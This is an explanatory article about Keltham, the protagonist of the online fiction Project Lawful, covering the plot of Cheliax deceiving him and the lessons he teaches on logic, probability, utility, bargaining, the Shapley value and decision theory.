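# Keltham, the Protagonist of Project Lawful

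## Who Keltham is and what happens to him

Keltham is the central character of *Project Lawful*, also known as *planecrash*, a very long work of online fiction that Eliezer Yudkowsky and a writer using the name Lintamande began in 2021. He comes from dath ilan, an alternative Earth whose people learn mathematics and careful reasoning from childhood. He dies in a plane crash, wakes in a medieval world of gods and magic, and begins teaching logic, probability and bargaining to students in Cheliax, a country that serves the god of Hell. His hosts want to learn everything he knows, and they work hard to keep him from learning what Hell is like.

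People who discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, mention Keltham mainly because of those lessons. Yudkowsky has written about alignment and rationality since the early 2000s, and the story brings together ideas from many of his essays. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, has a *Dath Ilan* page that lists posts drawing on Keltham's home world. One is David Udell's "Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility", where corrigibility means an AI system's readiness to let people correct it. Keltham's opinions are not necessarily Yudkowsky's, though. Keltham is a teenager, and the plot depends on a very large mistake he makes.

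### Format, authors and length

*Project Lawful* is a glowfic, meaning fiction that two or more authors write as a series of forum posts, each author voicing particular characters. *What is a Glowfic?* (Wes F, 2022) compares it to an internet forum where fictional people answer one another. Most posts include a picture of the character who is speaking or thinking, and the authors change the picture to suit the character's mood. Occasionally a post shows only the character's face. According to the Glowfic Wiki's *Real quick glowfic 101*, the genre began as a collaboration between the writers Alicorn and Kappa on the blogging site Dreamwidth, and later moved to its own website.

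Yudkowsky, who posts as "Iarwain", writes Keltham. Lintamande writes Carissa Sevar, the wizard who becomes Keltham's guide, and most of the world around them, and a few other authors write smaller parts. This suits a story about deception, because when Keltham asks a question that might expose the lie, someone other than Yudkowsky usually has to think of the answer. The text also shows signs of improvisation. According to TV Tropes' *Project Lawful* page, Carissa originally spoke of a billion dollars in the first conversation, although neither world uses dollars. The post now reads "a billion gold".

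The story had passed one million words when Yudkowsky announced it on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, and readers estimate the finished text at about 1.8 million. It is divided into long threads rather than chapters, so fans have made a table of contents for the opening, with word counts, on the Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* page. The first three "books" in that table total about 91,000 words, the length of an ordinary novel, and take Keltham only as far as the lunch break after his first lectures. The story is for adults, with content warnings for torture, abuse and sexual material.

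### dath ilan, Golarion and Cheliax

Yudkowsky first described dath ilan in an April Fool's Day post, where he claimed to be an average person from that world with no original ideas. *Dath Ilan*, by Yudkowsky and Ravid, describes a parallel Earth that is much better at coordination than ours but has no better technology, and perhaps slightly worse. Its society is called Civilization. According to the Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan* page, the current version is Yudkowsky's "medianverse", a world in which he would be the median person. Its schools teach children decision theory, the theory of how to choose well. An order of specialists called Keepers looks after knowledge that could harm the people who learn it. Civilization has also hidden its early history from its citizens, at great expense and for reasons it keeps secret, so Keltham arrives in a medieval country knowing almost nothing about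 how such countries work.

A separate story, *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity*, illustrates daily habits in dath ilan. An airliner loses its satellite links over the ocean. Before the captain and first officer discuss what to do, each forms an opinion privately, so that neither just follows the other. They disagree about whether the emergency radio will work and bet on it, 40 against 60, to find out who understands the emergency better. The captain gives the passengers the raw observations, and a steward stands ready to run a prediction market, in which passengers can bet money on possible explanations.

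Keltham wakes in Golarion, Lintamande's version of the setting of the role-playing game Pathfinder. Magic works there, and gods intervene in human affairs. The dead go to one of several afterlives, depending on whether they were Good or Evil and Lawful or Chaotic.

Cheliax is the country in Golarion that serves Asmodeus, the Lawful Evil god of Hell. Its rulers practise slavery, routinely use torture as a management tool, and employ mind-readers to find heretics. According to a footnote on the Glowfic Wiki, instructors in its temple schools watched for children who showed fondness for other children, and made them do Evil deeds until the feeling went away. A visitor could still admire that Cheliax educates women and lets them join the army, which many of its neighbours do not, and that devils keep their contracts to the letter.

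### What kind of person he is

Yudkowsky introduces Keltham as "an unusually selfish dath ilani" in the headnote to *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child*, an excerpt he published separately. In the excerpt, Keltham remembers a teacher, called a Watcher, telling his childhood class about an adult in very expensive new clothes who comes across a child apparently drowning in shallow water. Keltham believes he differs from the rest of his world about what people owe each other.

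Civilization pays people to have children when it wants more people like them. Keltham expects no such offer, because Civilization doesn't value his kind of selfishness. So he plans to get rich as an investor, marry about two dozen women and have 144 children at his own expense. He wants success on that scale, by a man Civilization thought hardly worth copying, to be evidence that its prediction was badly wrong and that several of the beliefs behind it probably were too.

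The story undercuts this plan twice. The first time, in Golarion, a spell called Owl's Wisdom improves Keltham's judgement for a few minutes, and he sees almost at once that he would never have had the 144 children. He would have tried to be special, failed, and taken an ordinary job that was somewhat better than average. He might have paid for one child, or decided that he was too strange and unhappy to have any.

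The second time comes much later, in a passage quoted on TV Tropes, and Keltham never hears of it. The narrator says that when he turned twenty, Civilization would have told him "that they did, in fact, want more of him". His selfishness was considered a little odd, and being less reflective than the average dath ilani was considered a real fault. But he also felt things more strongly, had more drive, and was happier than anyone would expect of someone who thought himself a misfit, and these traits would have outweighed his flaws. Civilization would have liked him to have four children, if only to learn whether the traits stayed together.

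Keltham had built his ambitions on a forecast that he never tested and that was wrong. He was right that Civilization held selfishness against people, but he didn't ask what it would think of everything else about him. This is an awkward gap for someone who goes on to lecture others about testing their beliefs, and it fits the narrator's complaint that he reflects too little.

His selfishness also has firm limits. When he first prays in Golarion, he uses a writing exercise from home to work out what sort of god he should address. He imagines a world in which he is the median person, much as dath ilan is a world in which Yudkowsky would be the median person. Its inhabitants do not count as Good by Golarion's standards, but they keep their promises and never betray a business partner, even if nobody would find out and the world were ending the next day. Keltham's selfishness means pursuing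 his own interests through honest trade, without cheating. By the late thread *the meeting of their minds*, he is prepared to risk all of Creation to end Hell, and has given up his own happiness to do it. The narrator looks back on the young man who arrived and concludes that "he wasn't that selfish, in the end".

He is also very sure of himself. On the troubled airliner in *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity*, his seatmate Thellim remarks that the plane seems to have been carried off to another world, as happens in a popular kind of adventure story. Keltham instantly offers a bet: "One hundred to one against up to my current life savings." He tells her that aliens would be a more ordinary explanation. In *Project Lawful* itself, he does get carried off to another world.

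### From the crash to the project

Civilization freezes nearly everyone who dies, in the hope of reviving them later. Keltham's plane crash is one of the few events that can prevent this, because it is violent enough to destroy his brain before anyone can preserve it. As far as he knows, he should be gone for good. Instead he wakes near the Worldwound, where demons pour into Golarion and armies hold them back, and there he meets Carissa Sevar.

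Carissa is a wizard serving with the Chelish army. Her ambitions are sensible for a subject of Cheliax. She wants to avoid the notice of anyone important, and eventually to die, go to Hell and have its devils remake her as one of them. She knows the process involves centuries of torture, but she thinks any existence is better than none and can hardly understand why someone would disagree. This makes her unusually well suited to deceiving Keltham, since much of her enthusiasm for Hell is real.

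Their first conversation goes wrong in a way that neither notices. Keltham reasons that his arrival must be a glitch, and that a glitch is when one should look for profitable strategies nobody has tried. Carissa suggests putting Asmodeus in touch with dath ilan, so that he can collect the souls of its people when they die. Keltham is delighted. In dath ilan, people who die without being frozen are gone for good, and he takes this as an offer to end such deaths.

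Carissa also reads his mind soon after he arrives. His thoughts are so orderly that she takes them as a hint of what it is like to have less free will. Asmodeus dislikes free will in mortals, and devils strip it away in Hell. Reading Keltham's thoughts makes her impatient to go there. Cheliax also learns early from the mind-reading that he is an honest stranger with advanced knowledge who wants to do business. Carissa's superiors move him away from the front to a guarded site, give him a group of clever young Chelish students, and let him start the research project that gives the story its name.

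Keltham insists on proper terms, so an interim contract requires Cheliax to pay the project whenever it uses his ideas. Both sides must also keep the ideas secret so that they can profit from them for longer. Keltham sees the secrecy as ordinary business caution, but it also helps his hosts keep him away from anyone who might tell him the truth.

By his thirteenth day Keltham is rushing his students through chemistry, and one suggestion from that lesson shows why Cheliax thinks he is worth so much effort. Burning coal adds a certain amount of heat to a forge, so the final temperature depends on how hot the fuel and air were at the start, and smiths who use cold air waste part of their fuel warming it. Golarion already uses fire elementals, magical creatures of flame, to heat water. Keltham guesses that an elemental cannot get hot enough to melt iron but could warm the air, fuel and ore first,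 leaving the coal to supply only the final, hottest stage. He admits that fuel may be too small a part of the price of metal for this to matter, and he asks to meet working smiths. He also hopes to use Prestidigitation, a minor spell that changes the colour and taste of objects, to cause chemical reactions that would otherwise need an industry Golarion lacks.

### Lessons in a country that reads minds

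Keltham remembers only principles and fragments of how to make steel and acid, so he can't give Cheliax the complete recipes that would satisfy it. Someone has to experiment until the methods work in a world with magic. He therefore wants colleagues who can reason as he does, which is why the plot includes his lectures, first on logic, then on probability and choice. His knowledge is of little use to students who haven't learned the way of thinking behind it.

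That way of thinking is dangerous to his students, because Keltham teaches them to notice when they are deceiving themselves, and life in Cheliax depends on self-deception. A student who takes the lesson seriously may discover that she does not believe in the worship of Asmodeus and has been avoiding the thought. A mind-reader can then find it. If she protects herself by not thinking, she learns nothing and fails the project, and Cheliax punishes failure too. TV Tropes notes that some students react very strangely when they turn out not to hold the faith they built their whole identity around.

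The students must also play versions of themselves who grew up in the gentler Cheliax that Keltham believes he is living in, and they consult one another by magical whisper about what these versions would say. During the chemistry lesson, Keltham jokes that dath ilan's four-year-olds master the material in minutes, and that the ones who fail are served for lunch. A student named Peranza, who wishes he would not say such things, asks her classmate Asmodia whether the Peranza she is playing would object aloud. Asmodia thinks not. She replies that Peranza probably minds the joke because she wants Civilization to be different from Cheliax, and that a woman from the pretend Cheliax would have no such strong feeling. Peranza learns something true about herself from this fairly good reasoning, and decides it is safest never to think anything again.

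To tighten its hold on the students, Cheliax also presses most of them into selling their souls to devils in return for Arcane Sight, a permanent ability to see magic. Keltham's hosts are trying to change him too, and hope that by the time he learns the truth he will be willing to stay. His own views help them, because selfishness is part of what Golarion means by Evil. One member of the project mocks another, Pilar Pineda, for serving Asmodeus so unselfishly that she resembles a holy knight. Keltham has spent his life defending selfishness, so he can hear the word "Evil" and suppose that he has found people who agree with him.

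Keltham does have doubts. The question of what happens in Hell comes up as early as that first lunch, and he sometimes considers whether everyone around him is part of a conspiracy. TV Tropes calls his attempts to find out "half-hearted or half-baked", which is harsh but hard to dispute. His hosts can read minds and control whom he meets, so even a thorough search might have failed. Still, although he knows how to test a suspicion and teaches the method to others, he does not apply it very thoroughly to people he has come to like and a project he very much wants to succeed.

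The deception lasts until the end of the sixth thread, "what the truth can destroy", when Keltham learns what Cheliax is, what it means by Evil, and what Hell does to the people in it. Korva, one of the Chelish women on the project, then goes through his mistakes from the past months one by one.

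## What Keltham teaches about reasoning and coordination

Keltham lectures on several branches of mathematics, and most lectures follow the same pattern. He starts with a general problem, such as how strongly to believe a claim, and lists properties that any good answer should have. He then argues that only one mathematical structure has all of them. Often a proof also shows that anyone who does things differently will, in some situation, make a choice that is bad by their own standards. Yudkowsky calls such proofs coherence theorems.

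The story's word for a structure picked out in this way is "spotlighted". The word appears in only a handful of posts, but in November 2025 a blogger named April (apriiori) generalized the idea in *spotlighted concepts*. For April, a mathematical concept is spotlighted if several apparently unrelated lines of thought lead to it, or if theorems show that nothing else has certain natural properties. We might expect aliens to find such a concept too.

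April's main example is the number e, about 2.718. The slope of the function e^x equals its height at every point, and only constant multiples of e^x share this property. Anyone who studies rates of change, including aliens, is likely to ask which functions behave like that. Students often meet e through compound interest instead, as the value that (1 + 1/n)^n approaches as n grows, but it isn't obvious why aliens would care about that expression.

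How strongly a mathematical result seems to single out one answer can depend on taste. The number e appears in a formula about circles, e^(iθ) = cos θ + i sin θ, but only if angles are measured in radians. Aliens who measured them in whole turns would have a similar formula with about 535.5 in place of e. Likewise, the conclusions in Keltham's lectures are only as compelling as the properties he starts from.

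Keltham expects Validity, Probability and Utility to hold in Golarion even if his physics does not. He tells his students that he is much surer of them than of why snowflakes there have sixfold symmetry. The shape of a snowflake depends on how matter behaves, which magic might change, but a proof that certain bets always lose money applies to any kind of coin.

### Validity

The story calls logic "Validity." An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation where its premises are true. The argument "All wizards can read, and Carissa is a wizard, so Carissa can read" is valid even in a world where wizards are illiterate and the first premise is false.

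A reader's index, *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful*, begins with this subject. The fan-made table of contents on the Glowfic Wiki places the lessons in chapters called "One Equals One" and "Syllogism", shortly before a more general one called "Absolute and Timeless Stuff". The students practise writing claims in symbols. One of them, Patxi, writes a formula that seems intended to mean that each thing is either red or blue but not both. Because a bracket is misplaced, by the usual conventions the formula means that everything is red.

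These exercises are based on first-order logic. The Open Logic Project's open textbook *forall x* starts with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", then adds names, predicates, identity, and quantifiers such as "every" and "some". Kurt Gödel proved that this logic is complete, meaning that any conclusion that follows from first-order premises has a finite proof. Per Lindström later proved that no more expressive logic can have both this kind of completeness and a technical property concerning the sizes of the structures its sentences describe.

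This is still the weakest example of Keltham's pattern, because first-order logic cannot uniquely describe the ordinary counting numbers. We can take every first-order statement that is true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and add a new name, c, with the statements "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", and so on. Any finite set of these statements is consistent, since c could be a very large ordinary number. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many statements, so the full set is consistent too. By completeness, some structure satisfies all the statements at once, and it contains a "number" greater than every ordinary one.

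Second-order logic, which can also talk about all sets of numbers, excludes these extra numbers, but no proof system can prove all of its valid sentences. The choice between first-order and second-order logic therefore depends partly on whether someone cares more about complete proofs or about describing exactly the counting numbers. The story presents Validity and the probability axioms as among the most strongly spotlighted ideas. That seems right for the general idea of never reasoning from true premises to a false conclusion, but much less so for first-order logic in particular.

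### Probability

Suppose a student is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. If she bets according to her beliefs, she will pay 60 coppers for a ticket worth 100 coppers if it rains, and another 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it stays dry. She will have spent 120 coppers and will get back 100, whatever the weather. If her two confidences were 40% each, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 80 and collect 100. She avoids a guaranteed loss only when the two numbers add up to 100%.

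A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Similar bets support the other rules of probability. If someone plans to revise her beliefs in any way other than by Bayes' theorem, a bookmaker who knows the plan can also offer her bets before and after the evidence arrives that together guarantee a loss.

Cox's theorem reaches the same conclusion without using bets. As apriiori explains, any way of measuring uncertainty that meets a few reasonable-looking conditions is ordinary probability in another notation. April wonders whether quantum mechanics makes it a mistake to assume that uncertainty can be measured with ordinary real numbers. Even so, the agreement between two very different arguments is a good example of spotlighting.

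Much of the teaching is more basic than this. In one exercise, 40% of fifth-circle wizards know the spell Dimension Door, 80% know at least one of Dimension Door and Teleport, and 30% know both. Keltham asks how many know Teleport. A student named Gregoria imagines a hundred wizards. Forty of the eighty know Dimension Door, so the other forty know only Teleport, and adding the thirty who know both gives seventy. She worries she did it wrong, because she didn't use the rule from earlier in the lesson.

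Keltham also uses simple mathematics to learn about a country he has barely seen. Golarion measures Intelligence as a number, and he has learned how widely the scores spread around the average. Assuming a bell curve, he calculates that for each person with a score of 18 there should be six or seven with 17, about 40 with 16, 200 with 15 and 650 with 14. Meritxell, another student, guesses that her academy class had about ten people with 14 and ten with 15. Since people with 14 are roughly three times as common, Keltham infers that a person with 15 is about three times as likely to be admitted. Asmodia asks how he could know this when he has just arrived. This should worry his hosts, who are preparing a false history of Cheliax for him, because he can check its numbers against one another.

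### Utility

Keltham's lectures on Utility are about preferences. A merchant might prefer a ring to a cloak, the cloak to a wand, and the wand to the ring, and be willing to pay one copper for any swap she likes. If she starts with the wand, a trader can sell her the cloak for the wand and a copper, then the ring for the cloak and another copper, and finally the wand for the ring and a third. She now has the same wand and three fewer coppers, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Such behaviour shocks Keltham, who speaks of "being so chaotic that it violates coherence theorems".

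A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern goes further. It applies to an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers.
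- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

One can then give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always chooses the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average. This assignment is called a utility function. If a more sensible merchant likes the ring best and the wand least, we can set the ring's utility at 1 and the wand's at 0. If she is indifferent between the cloak and a gamble with a 70% chance of the ring and a 30% chance of the wand, the cloak's utility is 0.7.

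The theorem puts no limits on what an agent wants. Keltham can have a utility function, and so can a devil who wants to torture him. This fits the setting, where Hell is Lawful.

Keltham teaches that science needs Utility as well as Probability. When a student asks whether Probability is for understanding the world and Utility for improving it, he says not exactly. How to update on evidence doesn't depend on what one wants, but scientists also have to decide which experiments to run, and that is a choice like any other. Even turning one's head to look at something is an action, taken because the view might be informative.

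### How much coherence theorems prove

Yudkowsky makes his non-fiction case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He describes "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and says he doesn't know even 5% of the variants. He also applies the argument to machines, saying that an advanced AI might have inconsistent preferences because consistency takes too much computation, but humans would be even less able to spot the inconsistency. He suggests it may therefore make sense for us to treat the AI's preferences as if they were coherent.

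Critics object that money pumps prove less than this. The merchant lost money because her preferences were circular, but an agent can lack a utility function without having circular preferences. Suppose a wizard can't rank a cloak against a ring, or against the ring plus a gold coin, though she prefers the ring with the coin to the ring alone. If she valued the cloak and the ring equally, she would prefer the ring with the coin to the cloak. She doesn't, so no single number for the cloak can fit her preferences.

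A trader might try to exploit this by offering her the cloak for her ring and coin, and then the ring alone for the cloak. She has no objection to either trade on its own, but together they cost her a coin. She can protect herself by never accepting something worse than an option she has already given up. She then refuses the second trade and loses nothing, though she still has no utility function.

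Defenders can reply that once she has given up the ring and coin, she acts as though she prefers the cloak to the plain ring, so her behaviour looks more like a complete ranking the more she trades. That is true, but the ranking depends on which trades came first, and she didn't hold it at the start. The critics seem to have the stronger case. Money pumps are a good argument against circular preferences, but the demand that an agent be able to compare everything needs a separate argument.

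It is also unclear what the numbers describe. A philosopher's draft, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, contrasts two views. Realists think probabilities stand for beliefs that an agent really has and that help cause its preferences. Constructivists think the preferences come first and the probabilities are a convenient way to summarise them. The draft discusses Zynda's point from 2000 that the same choices also fit degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, if one changes the rule for combining them with desires. For example, one could replace each probability p with 9p + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10, and adjust the arithmetic so that the agent's choices stay the same.

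None of this weakens Keltham's lessons much as advice. A student who discovers that her preferences are circular has a good reason to change them. apriiori, though, cautions against using such theorems to justify foolish behaviour, since people have limited time and memory. The theorems alone also don't establish that any sufficiently intelligent mind will have a utility function.

### Is everyone lying to him?

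Keltham applies Probability to his own situation. He talks openly with his students about the "Conspiracy world", in which everyone around him is deceiving him, and looks for evidence that would be more likely there than in the world his hosts describe.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 0.1% is the same as odds of 1 to 999. For each new piece of evidence, one estimates how likely it would be with a conspiracy and without one, then divides the first number by the second. Multiplying the old odds by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* points out that this requires imagining each hypothesis as true, including the ones that seem unlikely. Keltham therefore has to imagine what a conspiracy of intelligent people would do.

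An estimate about birds makes Keltham wonder whether Golarion has far more people than his hosts admit. The students estimate that one bird in a thousand is really a wizard's familiar or a spy. Keltham puts dath ilan's bird population at about 100 billion. If Golarion has as many, 100 million of them are false, in a world that supposedly has only a billion people. The students explain that they were thinking of birds that land on an academy windowsill and watch you, and he lets it go.

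While they are discussing it, a student named Ione asks playfully whether the wrong answer would have exposed them. Asmodia scolds her by magical message. She warns that Keltham may think people are twice as likely to ask such things if there is a conspiracy, and that ten clues like that would raise the probability of a conspiracy from 0.1% to more than 100%. Then she notices that this can't be right. She has doubled the probability instead of the odds. Doubling odds of 1 to 999 ten times gives 1,024 to 999, or about 51%, which would still be a disaster for Cheliax.

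Ione answers that Asmodia doesn't understand the world they are trying to fake. People who don't fear torture ask cheeky questions, and Keltham would notice if nobody around him dared to. A made-up example shows why this is good advice. Suppose honest students would tease him about conspiracies on 20% of days, and students following Ione's advice do so on 22%. The likelihood ratio for a day with teasing is only 1.1. Ten such days multiply the odds by about 2.6, so the probability that he is being deceived rises from 0.1% to about 0.26%. His hosts choose most of what he sees to look like an honest Cheliax.

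A long stretch without suspicious events doesn't clear them either. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of the initial 0.1% is for a clumsy conspiracy and half for a skilled one. A clumsy conspiracy has a 10% chance of getting through a week without a visible slip, and a skilled one has a 95% chance. After a clean week, the total probability falls only to about 0.05%, and nine-tenths of that is for the skilled version, so Keltham has mostly learned what kind of conspiracy he would be facing.

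With evidence this weak, the answer depends heavily on the starting figure. Someone who began at 5%, perhaps because a stranger with very valuable knowledge is an obvious target, would reach 12% after the same ten days of teasing. Keltham also teaches that people can check for possibilities nobody has thought of by seeing whether all their current hypotheses predict worse than they should. This check doesn't help much here, because his hosts are working hard to make events match what he would expect if they were honest.

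Keltham needs evidence that Cheliax couldn't stage, even at considerable expense, and by his own account, whether to seek it is a question of Utility. A small chance of helping Hell conquer the world justifies an expensive test. Instead he keeps working with his hosts for months, and doesn't conclude that the conspiracy is real until the thread "what the truth can destroy". Afterwards, in another country, Osirion, he learns of many spells that Cheliax had never mentioned in one visit to a library. By then he is suspicious of everything, and isn't sure that Osirion's money is real.

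### Coordination

Keltham's fourth principle is coordination, in which people act together so that all of them get more of what they want than they would separately. He says it is "less beautiful in its mathematics than the first three", and no single theorem determines a solution.

Suppose ten merchants would each gain 10 gold if someone cleared the bandits from a road, and clearing them costs 60. No merchant will pay 60 to gain 10, so the bandits stay. But if each pays 6, each comes out 4 ahead. If the gains were unequal, the merchants would also need a fair way to divide them, and Keltham uses the Shapley value for that. People in dath ilan have a saying for these cases, roughly that if what you are doing leads somewhere you don't want to be, you should do something else, and they are unusual in being able to act on it together.

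Some of their institutions are meant to keep this ability from producing a government nobody can control. Every project, company rule and regulation has one named person responsible for it. Keltham thinks people who distrust an official are often tempted to divide the official's power among several others, and that this basically never works because nobody can then tell who did what. He thinks it is better to leave the power with one person, record every use of it, and have someone else review the record. A Legislator must read each regulation aloud to accept responsibility for it. When that Legislator retires, another must do the same or the regulation lapses. Having to read regulations aloud also discourages laws too long for anyone to read.

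Voting in dath ilan works in layers. A voter chooses a Delegate, who needs at least fifty votes and gains less from each vote beyond two hundred, so that voters can talk to the person who represents them. Delegates choose Electors, Electors choose about a thousand Representatives, and the Representatives' votes determine nine Legislators. A voter can drop a Delegate immediately but must wait sixty days to add a new one, which makes it hard for a charismatic newcomer to take over in a week. Delegates may never serve in another branch of government, so nobody above them can reward obedience with a promotion. The design is thoughtful, but dath ilan is Yudkowsky's invention, so its success there doesn't show that it would work in reality.

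Civilization also prepares for the possibility that all of this fails. It holds annual festivals where people rehearse overthrowing the government. Counting these festivals, it spends more on being able to defeat its own military than on the military itself. A Keeper can prevent anyone from firing or demoting the military's chief or cutting the chief's pay, so that the chief can refuse an order to crush the public. Keltham claims that if a tyranny arose anyway, everyone would wait for an obvious date, such as an eclipse or the end of the year, and rebel at the same moment.

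The plan doesn't depend on surprise, so it can work even if the tyrant, who would also know the date, has soldiers waiting. Suppose the police can arrest 500 people a day and 10,000 people are willing to rebel. If 100 rebel each day, the police catch them all. If all 10,000 rebel on the same day, 9,500 remain free, or 8,000 if the government uses its advance warning to quadruple its police. Nobody can change the date of an eclipse, and the soldiers are citizens who have attended the same festivals.

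A government could still arrest likely leaders in advance, or frighten people into doubting that their neighbours will turn up. The festivals help counter that doubt, because everyone has seen their neighbours take part. The people of Cheliax have no such rehearsals, and their rulers have mind-readers who can find a rebel long before the eclipse.

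## How Keltham divides gains and answers threats

Merchants who could clear a road together still have to agree on how much each will pay. Children in dath ilan first meet this kind of problem in a game. Two children solve a puzzle that needs both of them, and a machine offers them 12 jellychips, a kind of sweet. One child sets a dial to propose a split. If the other doesn't press a button to accept it, neither child gets anything.

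Economists know this as the ultimatum game. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* describes a version in which an experimenter offers two subjects $10 to divide and they play only once. A responder who considers only the money should accept $1, because the alternative is nothing, and a proposer who knows this need not offer more. In experiments, however, people almost always accept $5 and refuse more often as the offer falls below that.

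### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

The children learn to refuse unfair offers only some of the time. If the proposer's fair share is f and he tries to keep a larger amount x, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below f/x. On average he then gets slightly less than f, so he would have done better to propose the fair split. Refusing every offer below half would also give him a reason to be fair, but both would get nothing whenever they honestly disagreed about what is fair.

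If there are 10 units to divide and the fair split is 5 each, she accepts a 6:4 split slightly less than 5/6 of the time and a 7:3 split slightly less than 5/7 of the time. The acceptance rates in this table are made-up examples that fit the rule.

| Split (proposer : responder) | f/x | She accepts | His average gain | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:5 | 100% | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6:4 | 83.3% | 82% | 4.92 | 3.28 |
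| 7:3 | 71.4% | 70% | 4.90 | 2.10 |
| 8:2 | 62.5% | 61% | 4.88 | 1.22 |

Her chance of accepting falls a little further below f/x as the offer gets worse, so he loses slightly more by being greedier. She also loses by the rule, because when he offers 4 she averages only 3.28 instead of taking 4 for certain. She could instead accept with a probability equal to her share of the total. An even split would still be his best choice, but she would accept an offer of 4 only 40% of the time and average 1.6.

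*Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post, quotes the scene from the story. Under the rule, the responder only cancels what the proposer would gain by being unfair, and a Watcher reminds the children that it isn't about "retaliating harder" against worse offers. A 6:4 offer could be an honest mistake, and children who disagree slightly about fairness still complete most of their trades. They keep playing until refusals become rare, and a child who thinks she got too much sometimes tosses a jellychip back.

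The children's rule works less well among strangers, when a proposer can't tell who follows it. If he always keeps 8, he averages 4.88 with people who follow the rule and gets 8 from people who accept anything. He does better than an honest proposer even if only 4% of people accept anything. If everyone else refused unfair offers outright, he would do better only if more than 62.5% of people accepted anything. The rule wastes little because it punishes unfair offers so lightly, but this also means that it depends on nearly everyone following it or on the proposer knowing whom he is dealing with.

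The LessWrong post describes a similar attempt in a year-end pay review. Its writer, who runs a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, told the boss in advance that the chance of staying would be 100% after the highest available rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% after a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, so the writer rolled a ten-sided die, got a 6, and stayed.

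This is a looser use of the idea, because the author didn't work out what the company would save by giving a low rating, so couldn't know whether these odds cancelled the saving. We also can't learn much from the outcome, since it had a 90% chance of happening anyway. A commenter warned that in most workplaces, colleagues would see this as a nasty trick and stop trusting the person who tried it.

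Another commenter objected that whoever commits first still has the advantage. A proposer could say that he fixed his offer at 20% before he knew whom he would be playing. The responder's schedule can no longer change his offer, so she seems to have no reason to follow it. A defender of the rule would say that she should follow it anyway, because making exceptions for people who commit early would give everyone a reason to do so.

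The responder could also try to get more than half. A commenter suggested that she could announce that she will accept with a probability equal to the square of her share. The proposer's best reply is to offer her two-thirds, which she accepts 4/9 of the time. She then averages about 3 of the 10 units, less than she would get from an even split. She would do better to always refuse anything below 8, because a proposer who cares only about this one game would give in. Since she can enforce any split by choosing which offers to accept, the players need some other way to decide which split is fair.

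### The Shapley value

For this Keltham uses the Shapley value. To calculate it, imagine that the participants join a project one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the total gain rises when they join. Then average each person's credit over every possible order of joining. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only method of division that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
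- Symmetry: two people who contribute the same to every possible group get the same share.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same people run two unrelated projects, each person's share of the combined gain is the sum of their shares in the two projects.

In a harder stage of the children's game, one player sometimes has to work much more than the other. One child proposes that both rate their own effort from 0 to 12 and divide the jellychips in that ratio. If one child's effort is equivalent to 3 jellychips and the other's to 1, the children would divide the 12 jellychips 9 and 3.

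A reader pointed out that the Shapley value gives a different answer. After subtracting the cost of the work, the pair gain 12 − 4 = 8. Neither can solve the puzzle alone, so whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 8. Each child is second in half of the orders, so each should gain 4. Adding back their costs gives payments of 7 and 5. Under the children's division, the one who worked harder gains 6 and the other gains 2.

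Both methods reward a child who exaggerates her effort. Keltham's students in Golarion don't see why the harder stage should change anything, and would keep splitting the jellychips evenly. If each child gets 6, the one who does the harder stage comes out 3 ahead and the other comes out 5 ahead. That is less fair in any one round, but nobody can gain by lying, and the difference should roughly even out if the children take turns at the harder stage.

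The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a participant. In a reader's parody, Keltham negotiates with Cheliax over a million diamonds. They can produce the diamonds only together, so each should get half. Then a devil reveals that an old contract lets Hell veto the deal. Now all three must agree, so the whole gain arrives when the last of them joins. Each is last in a third of the possible joining orders, so Keltham's share falls to a third. With n added veto holders, his share is 1/(n + 2), so a committee of 98 devils with a veto each would leave him with 1%.

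The devils seem to be on Cheliax's side, so the two should probably count as one party, which would restore Keltham's half. But none of Shapley's four conditions requires this grouping, so someone has to decide who the parties are before the calculation starts.

Shapley's theorem is also weaker than the coherence theorems that Keltham uses for belief and preference. A merchant who thinks people should divide profits in proportion to effort rejects one of Shapley's conditions, but her preferences can still be consistent, and that view alone doesn't make her vulnerable to a money pump. Two consistent people can therefore disagree about fairness, and neither can prove by this kind of argument that the other is mistaken.

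### Why Keltham refuses threats

A responder who refuses 2 units gives up something she wants. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, explains why refusing could be reasonable. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it.

A standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if the man is going to pay $100 on arrival. The driver is very good at telling whether people mean what they promise. Causal decision theory, which looks only at what an action causes, advises the man to keep his money once he is in town. But the driver can predict that a man who reasons this way won't pay, and leaves him in the desert. Functional decision theory advises the man to pay. His choice in town is the one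 the driver predicted, so he should treat it as also deciding whether he gets rescued.

Threats are similar, except that the agent wants to be someone who won't give in. In Keltham's example, someone threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes. Breaking your arm takes effort and gains him nothing, so the robber makes the threat only because he expects it to work. If he could predict that you would refuse, he would have no reason to make it. The people of dath ilan would refuse even if aliens demanded $5 and threatened to destroy the universe.

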